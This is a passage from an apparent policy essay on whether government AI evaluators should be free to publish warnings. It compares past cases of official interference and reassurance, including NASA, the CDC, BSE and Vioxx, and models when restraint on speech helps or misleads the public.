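The US centre, like NOAA, is part of the Commerce Department. Commerce officials could put out a statement in the centre's name that contradicted its own testers, perhaps by calling a worrying result "preliminary". Outsiders would find this harder to check than NOAA's 2019 statement, because the hurricane forecasts were online but only the government and the company could look up the hospital result.

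### The CDC's weekly disease reports

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a weekly bulletin, the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, that doctors and health officials rely on during outbreaks. Career scientists write and edit it. In 2020 political appointees in the parent department's press office began asking for a say in its reports on Covid-19. They relied on their position in the department rather than on any special rule.

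In September 2020, Politico used internal government emails to expose pressure on CDC scientists over their reports. In an August email, an adviser, Paul Alexander, accused the scientists of trying to "hurt the President" with reports about how the virus spread among children. He wanted the agency to change reports it had already published and to stop new ones until he had reviewed them. His boss, Michael Caputo, defended the reviews as a way to keep politics out of the science.

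A House of Representatives subcommittee on the pandemic then interviewed CDC staff and collected more documents. In its 2022 report, the Democratic majority found that appointees had tried to change, delay or rebut 18 of the weekly reports and a health alert, and had sometimes succeeded. The bulletin's editor, Charlotte Kent, testified that the CDC had held back a report on an outbreak at a Georgia summer camp until the agency's director, Robert Redfield, had testified to Congress. She also said she was told to delete Alexander's August email, and understood that the instruction came from Redfield. He denied ordering anyone to destroy it, and told the Senate that nobody had compromised the bulletin's scientific integrity.

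The subcommittee was a partisan body investigating the other party's administration, so its characterizations warrant some caution, but the emails are harder to dismiss. Caputo went on medical leave days after the story broke, and Alexander left the department.

Of these cases, the camp report comes closest to a delayed warning about an immediate danger. At least 260 of the 597 campers and staff had caught the virus, and schools were then deciding whether to reopen. But the delay seems to have lasted only days, and the subcommittee didn't identify anyone who caught the virus because of it.

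It is also a fairly close match for AI evaluation. Health agencies had the camp's test results and outside scientists did not, so a delay inside government delayed everyone. The hospital report could also be timed around an official's testimony, and a few days would matter more if the model were about to launch. One difference is that other scientists were studying how children spread the virus and could reach similar conclusions from other outbreaks, while nobody outside can test an unreleased model.

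### The EPA dissent letter

The disciplinary action at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2025 is a better guide to what might happen to an evaluator who signs an open letter. On 30 June that year, more than 200 current and former staff signed, some anonymously, a "declaration of dissent" addressed to the EPA administrator, Lee Zeldin. They accused the agency's leaders of ignoring scientific consensus to benefit polluters, dismantling its research office and creating a culture of fear.

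Within days the EPA put about 140 of the signatories on leave. It objected that they had signed with their official job titles and misled the public about the agency's work, and it announced "zero tolerance" for staff who undermined the administration's agenda. It later dismissed several of them and suspended others without pay.

Officials could see who had spoken because the signatories had published their names and the letter stayed online. No independent inquiry is known to have examined the punishments. In December 2025 a group of dismissed employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, arguing that the agency had violated the First Amendment. It is unclear whether the Board has decided their case.

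The dismissed signatories have a reasonable argument. Signing a letter of protest wasn't part of their jobs, so *Garcetti* shouldn't defeat their claim, and the letter concerned public policy and disclosed no secrets. The EPA would have to persuade the Board that the letter disrupted its work enough to justify dismissal. But even if the signatories won completely, they would win long after losing their salaries, and colleagues who were considering a letter of their own have already seen them dismissed.

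The reaction depended a good deal on who was in charge. Staff at the National Institutes of Health had published a similar declaration earlier in June, and the agency's director initially replied that respectful dissent in science was productive.

An AI evaluator could be in the same position without having tested a dangerous model. The draft post about a pause in AI training, for example, contained no test results. The EPA case is therefore relevant to whether evaluators can join public arguments about AI, but it has little bearing on whether a government would suppress a finding.

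### What the cases have in common

| Case | Facts or policy views? | Warning delayed or suppressed? | Science public anyway? | Harm to the public shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 2004–06 | Facts in press releases, and policy views in Hansen's interviews | Yes, some releases delayed, softened or cancelled | Yes, in journals and through universities | No |
| Canada, 2007–15 | Both, since the rules covered all press contact | Yes, in the press | Mostly, in journals | No, though coverage fell |
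| Nutt, 2009 | Mainly policy views, with some disputed facts | No | Yes | No |
| Hurricane Dorian, 2019 | Facts | No, officials undercut an accurate reassurance | Yes, the forecasts were online | No |
| CDC, 2020 | Facts and how to present them | Yes, at least briefly | Mostly, after delays | No |
| EPA, 2025 | Mainly policy views | No specific warning | Yes, the letter stayed online | No, though staff lost jobs |

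Interference is well proven at NASA, NOAA and the CDC, and Legault established that Canadian officials broke their own policies. But nobody has shown that a member of the public was injured as a result.

Proving that gagging a scientist caused an injury would require a warning that officials held back, somebody who would have acted on it, and an injury that the action would have prevented. For climate change this is close to impossible, because no particular flood can be traced to a press release that NASA didn't issue in 2004. The inquiries mostly weren't looking for injuries either. NASA's investigators asked whether the press office had obeyed the law, and Legault asked about access to information. Harm may therefore have gone unproven, but these cases don't show that gagging scientists leads to deaths. BSE, or "mad cow disease", is the stronger British example of a public health disaster,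 but it had more to do with official reassurance than with gagging scientists.

The fourth column probably explains much of the fifth. Officials could make these findings less noticeable but couldn't suppress them entirely, because somebody outside the agency also had them. Caltech had its own release ready when NASA cancelled the one on hydrogen, Colorado met the sea ice deadline that NASA missed, and Miller's paper was already in *Science*.

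In the hospital case, the company that made the model might be the only other party with the result. If AISI and the US centre had both tested the model, one might still publish when the other couldn't. After launch, outside researchers can run their own tests, though usually with the safeguards switched on. The gap is therefore widest in the weeks before release, and it lasts longer if the company never sells the model to the public.

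Interference with an AI evaluation would also be harder to discover. Hansen could complain to a newspaper without revealing a company's secrets, and an Environment Canada employee could leak an analysis of press coverage without endangering anyone. A tester who leaked the two drafts of the hospital report would take a much bigger legal risk, and few colleagues would have seen both versions. The lack of a proven case at AISI like the one at NASA is therefore only mildly reassuring.

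Official inquiries are also slow. The reviews of the Dorian statement took less than a year, but NASA's investigators reported more than two years after the press office refused Hansen's interview, and Legault took almost five years. Even a two-year inquiry would come too late to help the hospitals.

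## Past cases: BSE, Vioxx and official reassurance

BSE (mad cow disease) and the painkiller Vioxx both killed people. In each case officials had evidence of a possible danger but gave the public a milder account. Gagging was part of the problem, but much of the evidence was public in some form, and officials played it down, described it vaguely or took too long to act on it.

### A new disease in cattle

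BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy) destroys a cow's brain and is always fatal. British government vets identified it in November 1986. It spread through cattle feed that contained protein from the ground-up remains of other cattle. An infected cow usually looks healthy for about five years, so by the time farmers noticed sick animals, many others were already carrying the disease.

In the late 1980s, nobody knew whether people could catch BSE. Sheep have had a similar disease, scrapie, for more than two centuries, and it has never been known to harm anyone who ate them. If BSE behaved like scrapie, beef was safe. But people who caught BSE might take years to fall ill, so the lack of human cases was weak evidence that beef was safe.

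The first restrictions were on vets. In December 1986 the head of pathology at the government's veterinary laboratory wrote in a memo, which he marked confidential, that BSE could damage exports and might have implications for humans. For the first half of 1987 the State Veterinary Service barred its staff from publicising information about the disease. Vets on farms couldn't report a disease they had never heard of, and the official inquiry later criticised the embargo for making it harder to find out how far BSE had spread.

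Ministers learned of BSE on 5 June 1987. A ministry memo from about that time, quoted in The Herald's *Officials feared public alarm about BSE*, expressed concern that other countries might become alarmed and ban British cattle. It recommended no action beyond trying to keep publicity "well-informed and not unduly alarmist".

### From "most unlikely" to "safe"

In 1988 the government asked a small group of scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, to assess the risk from BSE. They reported in February 1989 that it was "most unlikely" to affect human health, but that the implications would be "extremely serious" if they were wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the first half of that judgement for years. The government came to treat a provisional opinion, based on thin evidence, as a scientific finding.

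The government banned the suspect feed in July 1988, and in November 1989 it banned brain, spinal cord and some other cattle offal from human food. The second ban made sense only if BSE might infect people. But according to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the government did not communicate that possibility to the public or to the people who had to implement and enforce these precautions.

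The reassurance probably did the most harm by making slaughterhouse workers less careful about removing spinal cord. Removing it cleanly is slow, unpleasant work, and a worker who has heard that beef is perfectly safe will treat the rule as a formality. In 1995 government inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that were supposed to be ready for sale.

Public alarm rose in May 1990, when vets announced that a cat had died of a disease similar to BSE. The chief medical officer declared that beef was safe for everyone to eat. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of television cameras. An expert might have understood "safe" to mean that the risk was very small once slaughterhouses had removed the offal, but most parents would have taken it to mean no risk. Parents also had no way to know that slaughterhouses weren't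 always removing the offal.

Some scientists outside government gave stronger warnings. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, called for infected herds to be slaughtered, but a committee of MPs dismissed his evidence as sensational. Lacey was free to speak, but the government had most of the data, and the public had little basis for deciding whether to believe him or the government.

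### The announcement of March 1996

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The European Union banned British beef exports a week later. When the inquiry finished its report in 2000, more than 80 people were dead or thought to be dying. The British total eventually reached 178.

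The BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, found no cover-up. It concluded that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE", because it sincerely believed that the risk to humans was remote. The report gave credit to most of those responsible for the response up to March 1996. It also rejected the popular theory that the agriculture ministry had a policy of favouring farmers over consumers.

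The Phillips inquiry into BSE said the government reassured the public because it was "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction". In the Commons debate on the report, an MP quoted Phillips as saying that the aim of this approach "was sedation" (Hansard, 2001). The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the link to human disease emerged, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government told them about other risks too.

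The finding that nobody lied is fair, but officials may still have misled the public. A minister who honestly believes that a risk is remote can mislead people by leaving out how uncertain the scientists were.

Nobody can reliably estimate how many lives franker statements would have saved. Many of the victims had probably eaten infected material before the offal ban of 1989, and some before anyone had identified BSE. A clear warning in 1990 would have come too late for them, but it might have helped others by making slaughterhouses take the ban seriously.

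Britain had a large outbreak of foot and mouth disease, which affects livestock, the year after the report came out. Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of the inquiry's three members, complained that the people handling the outbreak had overlooked the report. He feared that its 16 volumes would become a "£26m doorstop", according to Just Food.

### When a warning does harm

Officials who fear public overreaction are sometimes right. In October 1995, while the government still insisted that beef was safe, its drug safety advisers warned that some newer contraceptive pills carried twice the risk of blood clots of older pills, or roughly two women in 7,000 each year instead of one. Many women stopped taking the pill, and a common estimate is that England and Wales had about 13,000 extra abortions the following year. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than either kind of pill.

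The warning was accurate, and women had a right to it. But "doubled" sounds terrifying to someone who doesn't know how small the original risk was. Officials could have reduced the panic by giving both numbers prominently and telling women to keep taking their pills until they had seen a doctor. When officials fear an overreaction, they should usually still give the warning, but word it carefully.

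### The evidence against Vioxx

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx in May 1999. Its maker, Merck, had designed it to relieve arthritis pain with less stomach damage than older drugs such as naproxen. About 20 million people reportedly took it, and it brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, according to the Senate Finance Committee hearing record *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005).

VIGOR, a Merck trial with about 8,000 patients, provided the first strong evidence of a heart risk. Patients on Vioxx had 20 heart attacks, and those on naproxen had four. Because the trial had no placebo group, the difference could have arisen either because Vioxx was causing heart attacks or because naproxen was preventing them, and Merck argued for the second explanation.

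The FDA received the results in June 2000 and discussed them with outside advisers in February 2001. Merck changed the drug's label in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the results. Part of the delay came from the law, which didn't let the FDA order a company to use particular wording. The agency had to negotiate, and its main alternative was the drastic step of pulling the drug from the market.

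David Graham, a doctor who had worked on drug safety at the FDA for 20 years, described the evidence to the Senate in November 2004. The table mostly follows his account (Graham 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

| Evidence | Heart risk with Vioxx | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's Study 090, before approval | Nearly 7 times higher at a low dose | The first label did not mention heart attacks |
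| VIGOR, 2000 | 5 times higher than with naproxen at a high dose | Label change in 2002, but not under "Warnings" |
| Study of patient records, 2002 | 2 times higher at a high dose | No ban on the high dose |
| Graham's study, August 2004 | 3.7 times higher than with Celebrex, a rival drug, at a high dose, and 1.5 times at a low dose | The FDA was not considering a new warning |
| Merck's APPROVe trial, September 2004 | About 2 times higher than with a placebo | Merck withdrew the drug |

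The first row looks worse than it was, because Study 090 was small and recorded few heart attacks. The FDA also did speak publicly in September 2001, when it rebuked Merck for playing down the VIGOR results in its marketing. But Graham said the 2002 label change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

Even the modest risk at low doses mattered because so many people took the drug. If one in 100 users would have a heart attack in a given year without the drug, two million users would have 20,000 heart attacks. A drug that makes heart attacks 1.5 times as likely would add 10,000, but a doctor with 50 patients on it would probably not notice the increase.

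### The pressure on Graham

Graham had spent nearly three years on his study with Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider. The study used the records of 1.39 million patients, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. In August 2004 he prepared a poster for a conference in France, in which he concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose of the drug.

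He told the Senate that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and "basically threatened" to stop him from presenting the work. The head of the Office of New Drugs, the part of the FDA that had approved Vioxx, suggested in an email that he change it because the agency was "not contemplating" such a warning. One manager wanted to bar the poster and noted that Merck needed to know the results. At a meeting on 22 September, eight days before Merck withdrew Vioxx, another manager called the study "a scientific rumor".

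By the time of the hearing, a medical journal had accepted Graham's full paper, but his managers hadn't cleared it for publication. The FDA had posted a report of the study on its website on 2 November, the day of the presidential election, when few reporters were likely to notice it.

The FDA rejected Graham's account. Steven Galson, the acting head of its drug centre, called the charge of silencing "baloney" and said Graham had changed the conclusion on his own, KFF Health News reported. Galson also said that "all the drugs that are on the market have risks", according to CBS News' *FDA Denies Oversight Lapse*. KFF Health News' *FDA Responds to JAMA Studies on Cholesterol Drug Baycol, Reviews Records* reported that the agency also denied interfering with Graham's ability to give his personal opinion in public.

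That last statement doesn't really answer the complaint, because Graham could have been free to tell a reporter that he distrusted Vioxx while his managers were still holding back the study that explained why.

The agency's later conduct makes its denials harder to accept. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* cites a Washington Post report that FDA managers had anonymously phoned a whistleblower group to discredit Graham. The group said it had checked the allegations and found no merit in them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA's Drug Safety System Fails to Protect Public* (2004) reports that Galson called Graham's work "junk science" and contacted editors at *The Lancet*. That is an advocacy group's account, but the journal did publish the study in early 2005.

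The pressure on Graham probably caused few deaths, if any. It began in August 2004, and Merck had withdrawn Vioxx by the end of September because of its own trial. The slow response to VIGOR was much more serious. A leading medical journal had published those results by November 2000, so the data were available and the public mainly lacked a clear official warning.

The number of victims is uncertain. Graham's study suggested nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, enough to make Vioxx one of the worst drug disasters in American history. He preferred a range of 88,000 to 139,000, which he got by applying the risks in Merck's trials to everyone who took the drug. This range needs some caution because trial patients can differ from ordinary users in age, health and dose.

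### Depending on the company

Drug companies run most of the trials that the FDA uses to judge their products. There is good reason for this, since trials are very expensive and it seems fair that the company hoping to profit should pay. The FDA also checks the data itself. But the company chooses which questions to study, which comparison drug to use and how long to follow patients. Merck compared Vioxx with naproxen in the VIGOR trial because it wanted to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems, and that choice left the heart results open to two explanations.

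Since 1992, companies have also paid the FDA fees towards the cost of reviewing their drugs, and by 2004 the fees covered roughly half of that cost. In return, the FDA agreed to deadlines for its decisions, and patients got new medicines sooner. But until 2002 the FDA couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, so the money strengthened the staff who approved drugs much more than the staff who looked for problems later.

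Graham testified that the FDA's drug centre saw the industry "as its client", and the Senate committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, called the relationship "far too cozy". Neither man proved that industry fees had influenced the decisions on Vioxx. Graham was more concerned that the office that approved a drug also decided how to respond to later evidence against it, so acting on a warning could mean admitting a mistake. His own office could not act alone.

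He also objected that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone could show with 95 percent certainty that it wasn't, whereas most people take an umbrella if the chance of rain is 80 percent. His description of the statistics was loose, because a standard test measures how surprising the data would be if the drug were harmless, not how likely the drug is to be harmful. But he was right that demanding strong proof, which protects patients when a company claims its drug works, puts them at risk when someone claims the drug kills. With too low a standard, though, regulators would sometimes withdraw useful drugs over false alarms.

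### The reforms after Vioxx

Pharmaceutical Processing World's *‘Independent’ Drug Safety Office Seen As Goal of Senate Vioxx Investigation* (2004) reported that the FDA's witness at the hearing, Sandra Kweder, accepted that an independent drug safety office was "worth looking carefully at". The FDA also asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, to review the agency's system. Graham told senators not to expect "anything meaningful or effective" from that.

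He was partly wrong. The institute reported in September 2006 that the drug centre had too little money, unclear legal powers and an unhealthy working culture. A year later Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes. Congress also required companies to post more trial results publicly and told the FDA to build a system for spotting harm in large sets of health records, much as Graham had done with Kaiser's records.

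The same law dealt with delayed papers like Graham's. When an FDA scientist submits an article for clearance, a manager has 30 days to respond. If the manager misses the deadline, the scientist can treat the article as cleared and publish it with a disclaimer. AISI and the US centre have no known equivalent for their reports.

Congress did not create an independent safety office. It increased the fees that companies paid the FDA, but let the agency spend more of the money on safety. Graham kept his job at the FDA, and in 2010 he was publicly arguing for the withdrawal of the diabetes drug Avandia.

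### Reassurance about AI

The Southwood report has a fairly close parallel in AISI's work. If AISI published the hospital result with its usual caveat that the simulated network had no active defenders, a minister could truthfully say there was "no evidence" of a threat to well-defended hospitals. Most hospital managers would take this to mean their hospitals were safe, and some would put off the security work that protects them, much as slaughterhouses neglected the offal ban.

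Publishing the full report wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The government published Southwood's report in 1989, including the words "extremely serious", but those words had little effect on what the public heard. Evaluators may also need to correct a minister's summary, which British civil servants can't easily do in public.

Caveats can also disappear from alarming findings. AISI's directors called their November judgement "highly uncertain", and a prime minister seeking an international agreement on AI has a reason to leave those words out.

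The Vioxx case applies less well to AISI and the US centre. Neither body approves models, so neither has to defend an earlier decision to let a product on to the market. They also don't depend on fees from the companies they test. That could change if a government began to license AI models and charged companies for the reviews. The US centre already has a milder conflict of interest because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. AISI had a similar problem until July 2026, when it left a department that was also trying to attract AI investment.

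AI evaluators depend more on companies for evidence than the FDA did. Merck couldn't sell Vioxx in the United States without giving the FDA its data, while AI companies in Britain and the United States provide their models voluntarily. Graham could also get evidence from Kaiser without asking Merck, but evaluators have no such outside source for an unreleased model.

The biggest difference from AI is that doctors could eventually count the victims of BSE and Vioxx. The new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease was so distinctive that a surveillance unit could identify it from a few cases. Vioxx caused ordinary heart attacks, and nobody could trace an individual one to the drug, but researchers could find the increase by comparing thousands of patients. Investigators will be able to count some harms from AI in a similar way, including attacks on hospitals, if they can tell that a model carried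 them out. But the chance that people lose control of much more capable systems has to be forecast, and there may never be a series of small cases from which to estimate it.

This makes BSE the better guide for the most serious AI risks, because until March 1996 the danger to humans was also a forecast. The government had a plausible argument that the risk was remote, no human victims, and a valuable industry to protect. But BSE is famous because the reassurance turned out to be wrong. When officials calm the public about a remote risk and nothing happens, there is no equivalent of the £26 million BSE inquiry to establish whether they were right or lucky.

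## Whether limits on speech weaken warnings

Nobody can check a forecast about future AI against past cases, so people judge it largely by who makes it. Defenders of limits on evaluators' speech think a body that rarely raises the alarm is therefore more likely to be believed when it does. Critics think such a body will leave too many dangers unmentioned, and that the public will take its silence as a sign of safety, as many people did when officials appeared calm about BSE.

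### The case for restraint

The main argument for limits on speech is that they help people trust the warnings that are given. If AISI warned about every model that could write a convincing scam email, hospital managers would soon stop reading its warnings, even one about a model that can take over their network. Staying out of politics also helps maintain trust, for the same reasons that civil servants must be impartial.

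Evaluators who are restrained in public may also be freer to give ministers blunt advice in private. After three test runs, an evaluator might tell a minister that a model's safeguards look useless, but hesitate to publish this because the company would reply that three runs prove little. A minister who hears early guesses can start preparing before the evidence is complete. This benefit of public restraint is plausible but hard to check, since outsiders rarely see private advice. The November letter from AISI's directors was blunt, so if they expected it to be published, that expectation didn't make them timid.

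Companies have more reason to share unreleased models with testers who can keep information confidential, and attackers learn less from those testers. Britain's security agencies would presumably stop working with AISI if they expected it to publish details of their joint work.

These arguments justify removing the method of attack from a report, giving the company some notice, keeping advice to ministers confidential and perhaps staying out of campaigns. They do not require AISI to hide the score of seven out of ten once the model is on sale and the company has had time to fix it.

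### The case against restraint

The losses from successive limits multiply, even though each limit may look mild to the people who apply it. Suppose an evaluator reports four in five of the dangers they find, a manager passes on four in five of those reports, reviewers leave the meaning intact in four in five of the reports passed on, and officials release four in five of those. The public then receives a recognisable warning about only 41 percent of the dangers found (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

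The first of those losses is self-censorship, which can grow over time. An evaluator whose careful warnings have twice been edited into bland paragraphs may not bother to write a third. Managers then see fewer alarming drafts and may sincerely believe there is less cause for concern.

The warnings that do get published can also be an odd selection, because officials find it easiest to publish those that don't embarrass anyone they depend on. For example, the US centre publicly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 but not the American models that were better at hacking.

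### A hundred models, twenty of them dangerous

Invented numbers make the disagreement more precise. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous. An outspoken evaluator issues warnings for 90 percent of the dangerous models and 20 percent of the safe ones, while a restrained evaluator issues them for 30 percent of the dangerous models and 1 percent of the safe ones.

| Out of 100 models | Outspoken evaluator | Restrained evaluator |
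|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 20 dangerous models | 18 | 6 |
| Warnings about the 80 safe models | 16 | 0.8 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 53% | 88% |
| Dangerous models with no warning | 2 | 14 |

The restrained evaluator is much more believable than the other, but it misses seven times as many dangers. A hospital's choice between them should depend on what it would do with a warning.

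Suppose a dangerous model will cost the hospital £1 million unless the hospital takes precautions in time, and precautions cost £100,000 per model. Precautions are then worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 10 percent. Without an evaluator, the hospital should take them against all 100 models, at a total cost of £10 million. The restrained evaluator doesn't change that decision, because a model that gets no warning still has a 15 percent chance of being dangerous. With the outspoken evaluator, that chance falls to 3 percent, so the hospital can take precautions against only the 34 models with warnings. Its total cost falls to £5.4 million, including £2 million for the two dangerous models that got no warning.

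If precautions cost £600,000 per model, the restrained evaluator becomes more useful than the outspoken one. The hospital should now act only when the chance of danger is above 60 percent, so it should ignore the outspoken evaluator, whose warnings are right 53 percent of the time. It would then lose £20 million to the 20 dangerous models, the same as with no evaluator. Acting on the restrained evaluator's few warnings could cut this to about £18.1 million.

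Restraint is more useful when a warning calls for something drastic, such as stopping a launch. Frankness is more useful when the response is easy, such as installing security updates, and most of what AISI could tell a hospital is of this kind. An evaluator could serve both purposes by publishing all 34 warnings and marking the strongest seven as urgent.

The example also depends on why the second evaluator speaks less. It is more credible because it holds back a much larger share of false warnings than of true ones. Careful scientists might do this by running more tests, but officials who block warnings without reading them can't. If they stopped two-thirds of the outspoken evaluator's warnings at random, the public would hear about only six dangerous models, and the remaining warnings would still be right just 53 percent of the time. If officials preferred to block the most embarrassing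 warnings, and those tended to be the true ones, the remaining warnings would be less reliable than before.

### What silence tells the public

Suppose 20 of every 100 models are dangerous, and people believe that an evaluator reports 90 percent of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. They would expect 82 models to get no warning and two of those to be dangerous, so they would put the risk of a model without a warning at 2.4 percent. But if the evaluator reports only 30 percent of dangerous models, 94 models get no warning and 14 of them are dangerous, so the true risk is 14.9 percent. The public would underestimate the risk about sixfold, even though no one had told it anything false.

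Economists have studied when silence should worry people. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that under some conditions sellers can't benefit from hiding bad news. For example, five companies might have models that succeed in one, three, five, seven and nine of ten simulated attacks. Each can publish its score at no cost but can't lie about it.

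1. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average score of five, so the companies with scores of one and three publish to look safer.
2. Customers then assume that a silent company has an average score of seven, so the company with a score of five publishes.
3. The two silent companies now have an average score of eight, so the company with a score of seven publishes.
4. Only the worst company stays silent, and everyone can work out its score.

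Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this fails when customers don't know whether a seller has any information to hide. If there are also five companies that have never run the test, and their models would score five on average, the companies with scores of one, three and five still publish. But the average among the silent companies is now only 5.9, so the company with a score of seven does better by staying silent. The hospital model's score, also seven, could be hidden in the same way.

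An evaluator's silence about a model is hard for the public to interpret, as a seller's would be. AISI may not have tested the model, may have found nothing, or may have found something it can't publish. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that the British government doesn't provide a running commentary on which models AISI tests. For almost any model, then, the public can't rule out that AISI hasn't tested it.

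Limits on speech do less harm when people know that something is missing. The evaluator METR published a report in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR said Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence because it might help competitors. Readers couldn't see the evidence, but because they knew it was missing, they could trust the estimate a little less. For the same reason, a publicly known halt on publishing misleads people less than a secret one. Once people know that an evaluator can't speak, they can't infer anything from its silence, and they should go back to assuming that one model in five is dangerous.

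The theory also assumes that people think carefully about silence. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found in laboratory experiments that people who received no information were not suspicious enough of those who had withheld it. A busy hospital manager is unlikely to be more suspicious.

### Surveys of self-censorship

There is no known survey of AI evaluators about what they hold back. The closest evidence comes from other government scientists, and most of it has serious problems.

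*The Big Chill* (2013) reports a survey of Canadian federal scientists that their union, PIPSC, commissioned from a polling company. Of the 15,398 members invited, 4,069 (26 percent) took part. Ninety percent said they couldn't speak freely to the media about their work. Eighty-six percent said that if their department made a decision that could harm health, safety or the environment, they couldn't share their concerns with the public or the media without fear of censure or retaliation.

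The first question was whether the scientists could speak "freely and without constraints". Few employees could say yes, and 61 percent of the scientists favoured some restrictions in certain cases. A more informative figure is the 37 percent who said that, in the previous five years, managers or press officers had stopped them from answering a question within their expertise.

The union had an interest in alarming results, and frustrated scientists may have been more likely to reply. But even if every scientist who didn't reply would have felt free to raise a danger, the share who expected trouble for warning the public would fall from 86 percent of respondents to about 23 percent of everyone invited, which is still about 3,500 scientists.

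The American surveys ask about self-censorship more directly, but far fewer people answered. In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, worked with Iowa State University to survey staff at 16 federal agencies. *A Survey of Federal Scientists* (Larson and Connor, 2018) reports 4,211 usable replies from 63,126 eligible people, a response rate of under 7 percent overall and 3 percent at the EPA.

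Goldman, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration*, analysed survey answers about whether respondents had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, though nobody had explicitly told them to. At the EPA, 31 percent agreed that they had, compared with 26 percent at three Interior Department agencies, 16 percent at NOAA and 5 percent at the CDC. These differences may partly reflect how much each agency worked on climate.

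The EPA figure represents 124 people. If nobody else there censored themselves, that would be less than 1 percent of the eligible staff contacted, so the 31 percent is weak evidence about the EPA as a whole. Goldman and colleagues accept that the results aren't representative. The bias could go either way, since angry scientists might be more likely to reply and frightened ones less likely. Limits on speech also made self-censorship harder to measure, since officials at three agencies told some staff not to take the survey and other people refused because agency policy forbade unauthorised surveys.

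Fear of retaliation also seems to vary with an agency's leaders and history. At the FDA, 36 percent of respondents said in 2006, not long after the Vioxx hearings, that they couldn't express concerns openly without fear of retaliation. By 2018 this had fallen to 22 percent. At the EPA the share rose from 24 to 44 percent. Goldman and colleagues date the earlier EPA figure to 2015, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Surveys of Scientists at Federal Agencies* lists no EPA survey that year. The number of responses fits the group's 2007 survey, so the rise probably took eleven years.

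Response rates have fallen. Almost 30 percent of the EPA scientists contacted in 2007 replied. When the group surveyed six agencies in 2022, PEER calculated that it got 1,828 replies from 46,616 people, under 4 percent. AISI has roughly 100 employees, so a survey respondent there who gave their team and seniority would be easy to identify.

### Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

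If restraint makes experts more believable, people should trust a scientist less after seeing the scientist argue for a policy. Researchers have tested this, mostly with climate scientists.

In summer 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. The post had six versions, ranging from a plain finding about carbon dioxide to a call for a specific policy. Eos reported that his credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly. According to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, warned that it should "not be mistaken as a green light" to say anything.

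The same group then tested whether the policy mattered more than the advocacy. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, had 2,453 Americans read a newspaper opinion piece by Dr Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In some versions he only described the risks. In others he added a mild proposal, such as signs about hand washing, or a controversial one, such as compulsory flu shots. Of the eight comparisons with the purely factual versions, credibility fell in one, rose in three and showed no clear change in four. The fall was for compulsory flu shots, and was only 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. (The researchers later found that they had mislabelled the scale, with eight buttons numbered one to seven, though this affected every version.)

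In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch adults a text in which a scientist discussed replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found the scientist more credible when he urged them to do it, mainly because he seemed to care more about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to act. The topic was also one of the least controversial in climate policy.

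Stronger forms of activism do seem to reduce scientists' credibility. *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists’ Activism* describes two experiments with 491 and 636 people. In the first, participants rated a conventional activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical than a scientist who communicated with the public, but just as persuasive. In the second, civil disobedience lowered both a scientist's ratings and trust in the scientist's field.

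Institutions may also have more to lose than individuals. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* describes a large experiment on the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. Learning of the endorsement greatly reduced trust in the journal among Donald Trump's supporters and made them less likely to ask for its articles on vaccines. It did little to raise trust among Biden's supporters.

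None of these experiments involved a government evaluator, an AI system or a warning that turned out to be false. They also measured the reactions of ordinary readers, whereas AISI most needs the trust of ministers and companies. They still support a rule against endorsing parties much better than a rule against expressing personal opinions. An evaluator who called for a pause in AI training might lose some credibility with people who oppose one, as Dr Wilson did when he called for compulsory flu shots. None of the experiments suggests that scientists lose trust by reporting an alarming result plainly.

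### Company employees in 2026

AI companies employ people with much the same skills as government evaluators but under different rules. In 2026 some of these employees warned the public more forcefully than any serving evaluator did.

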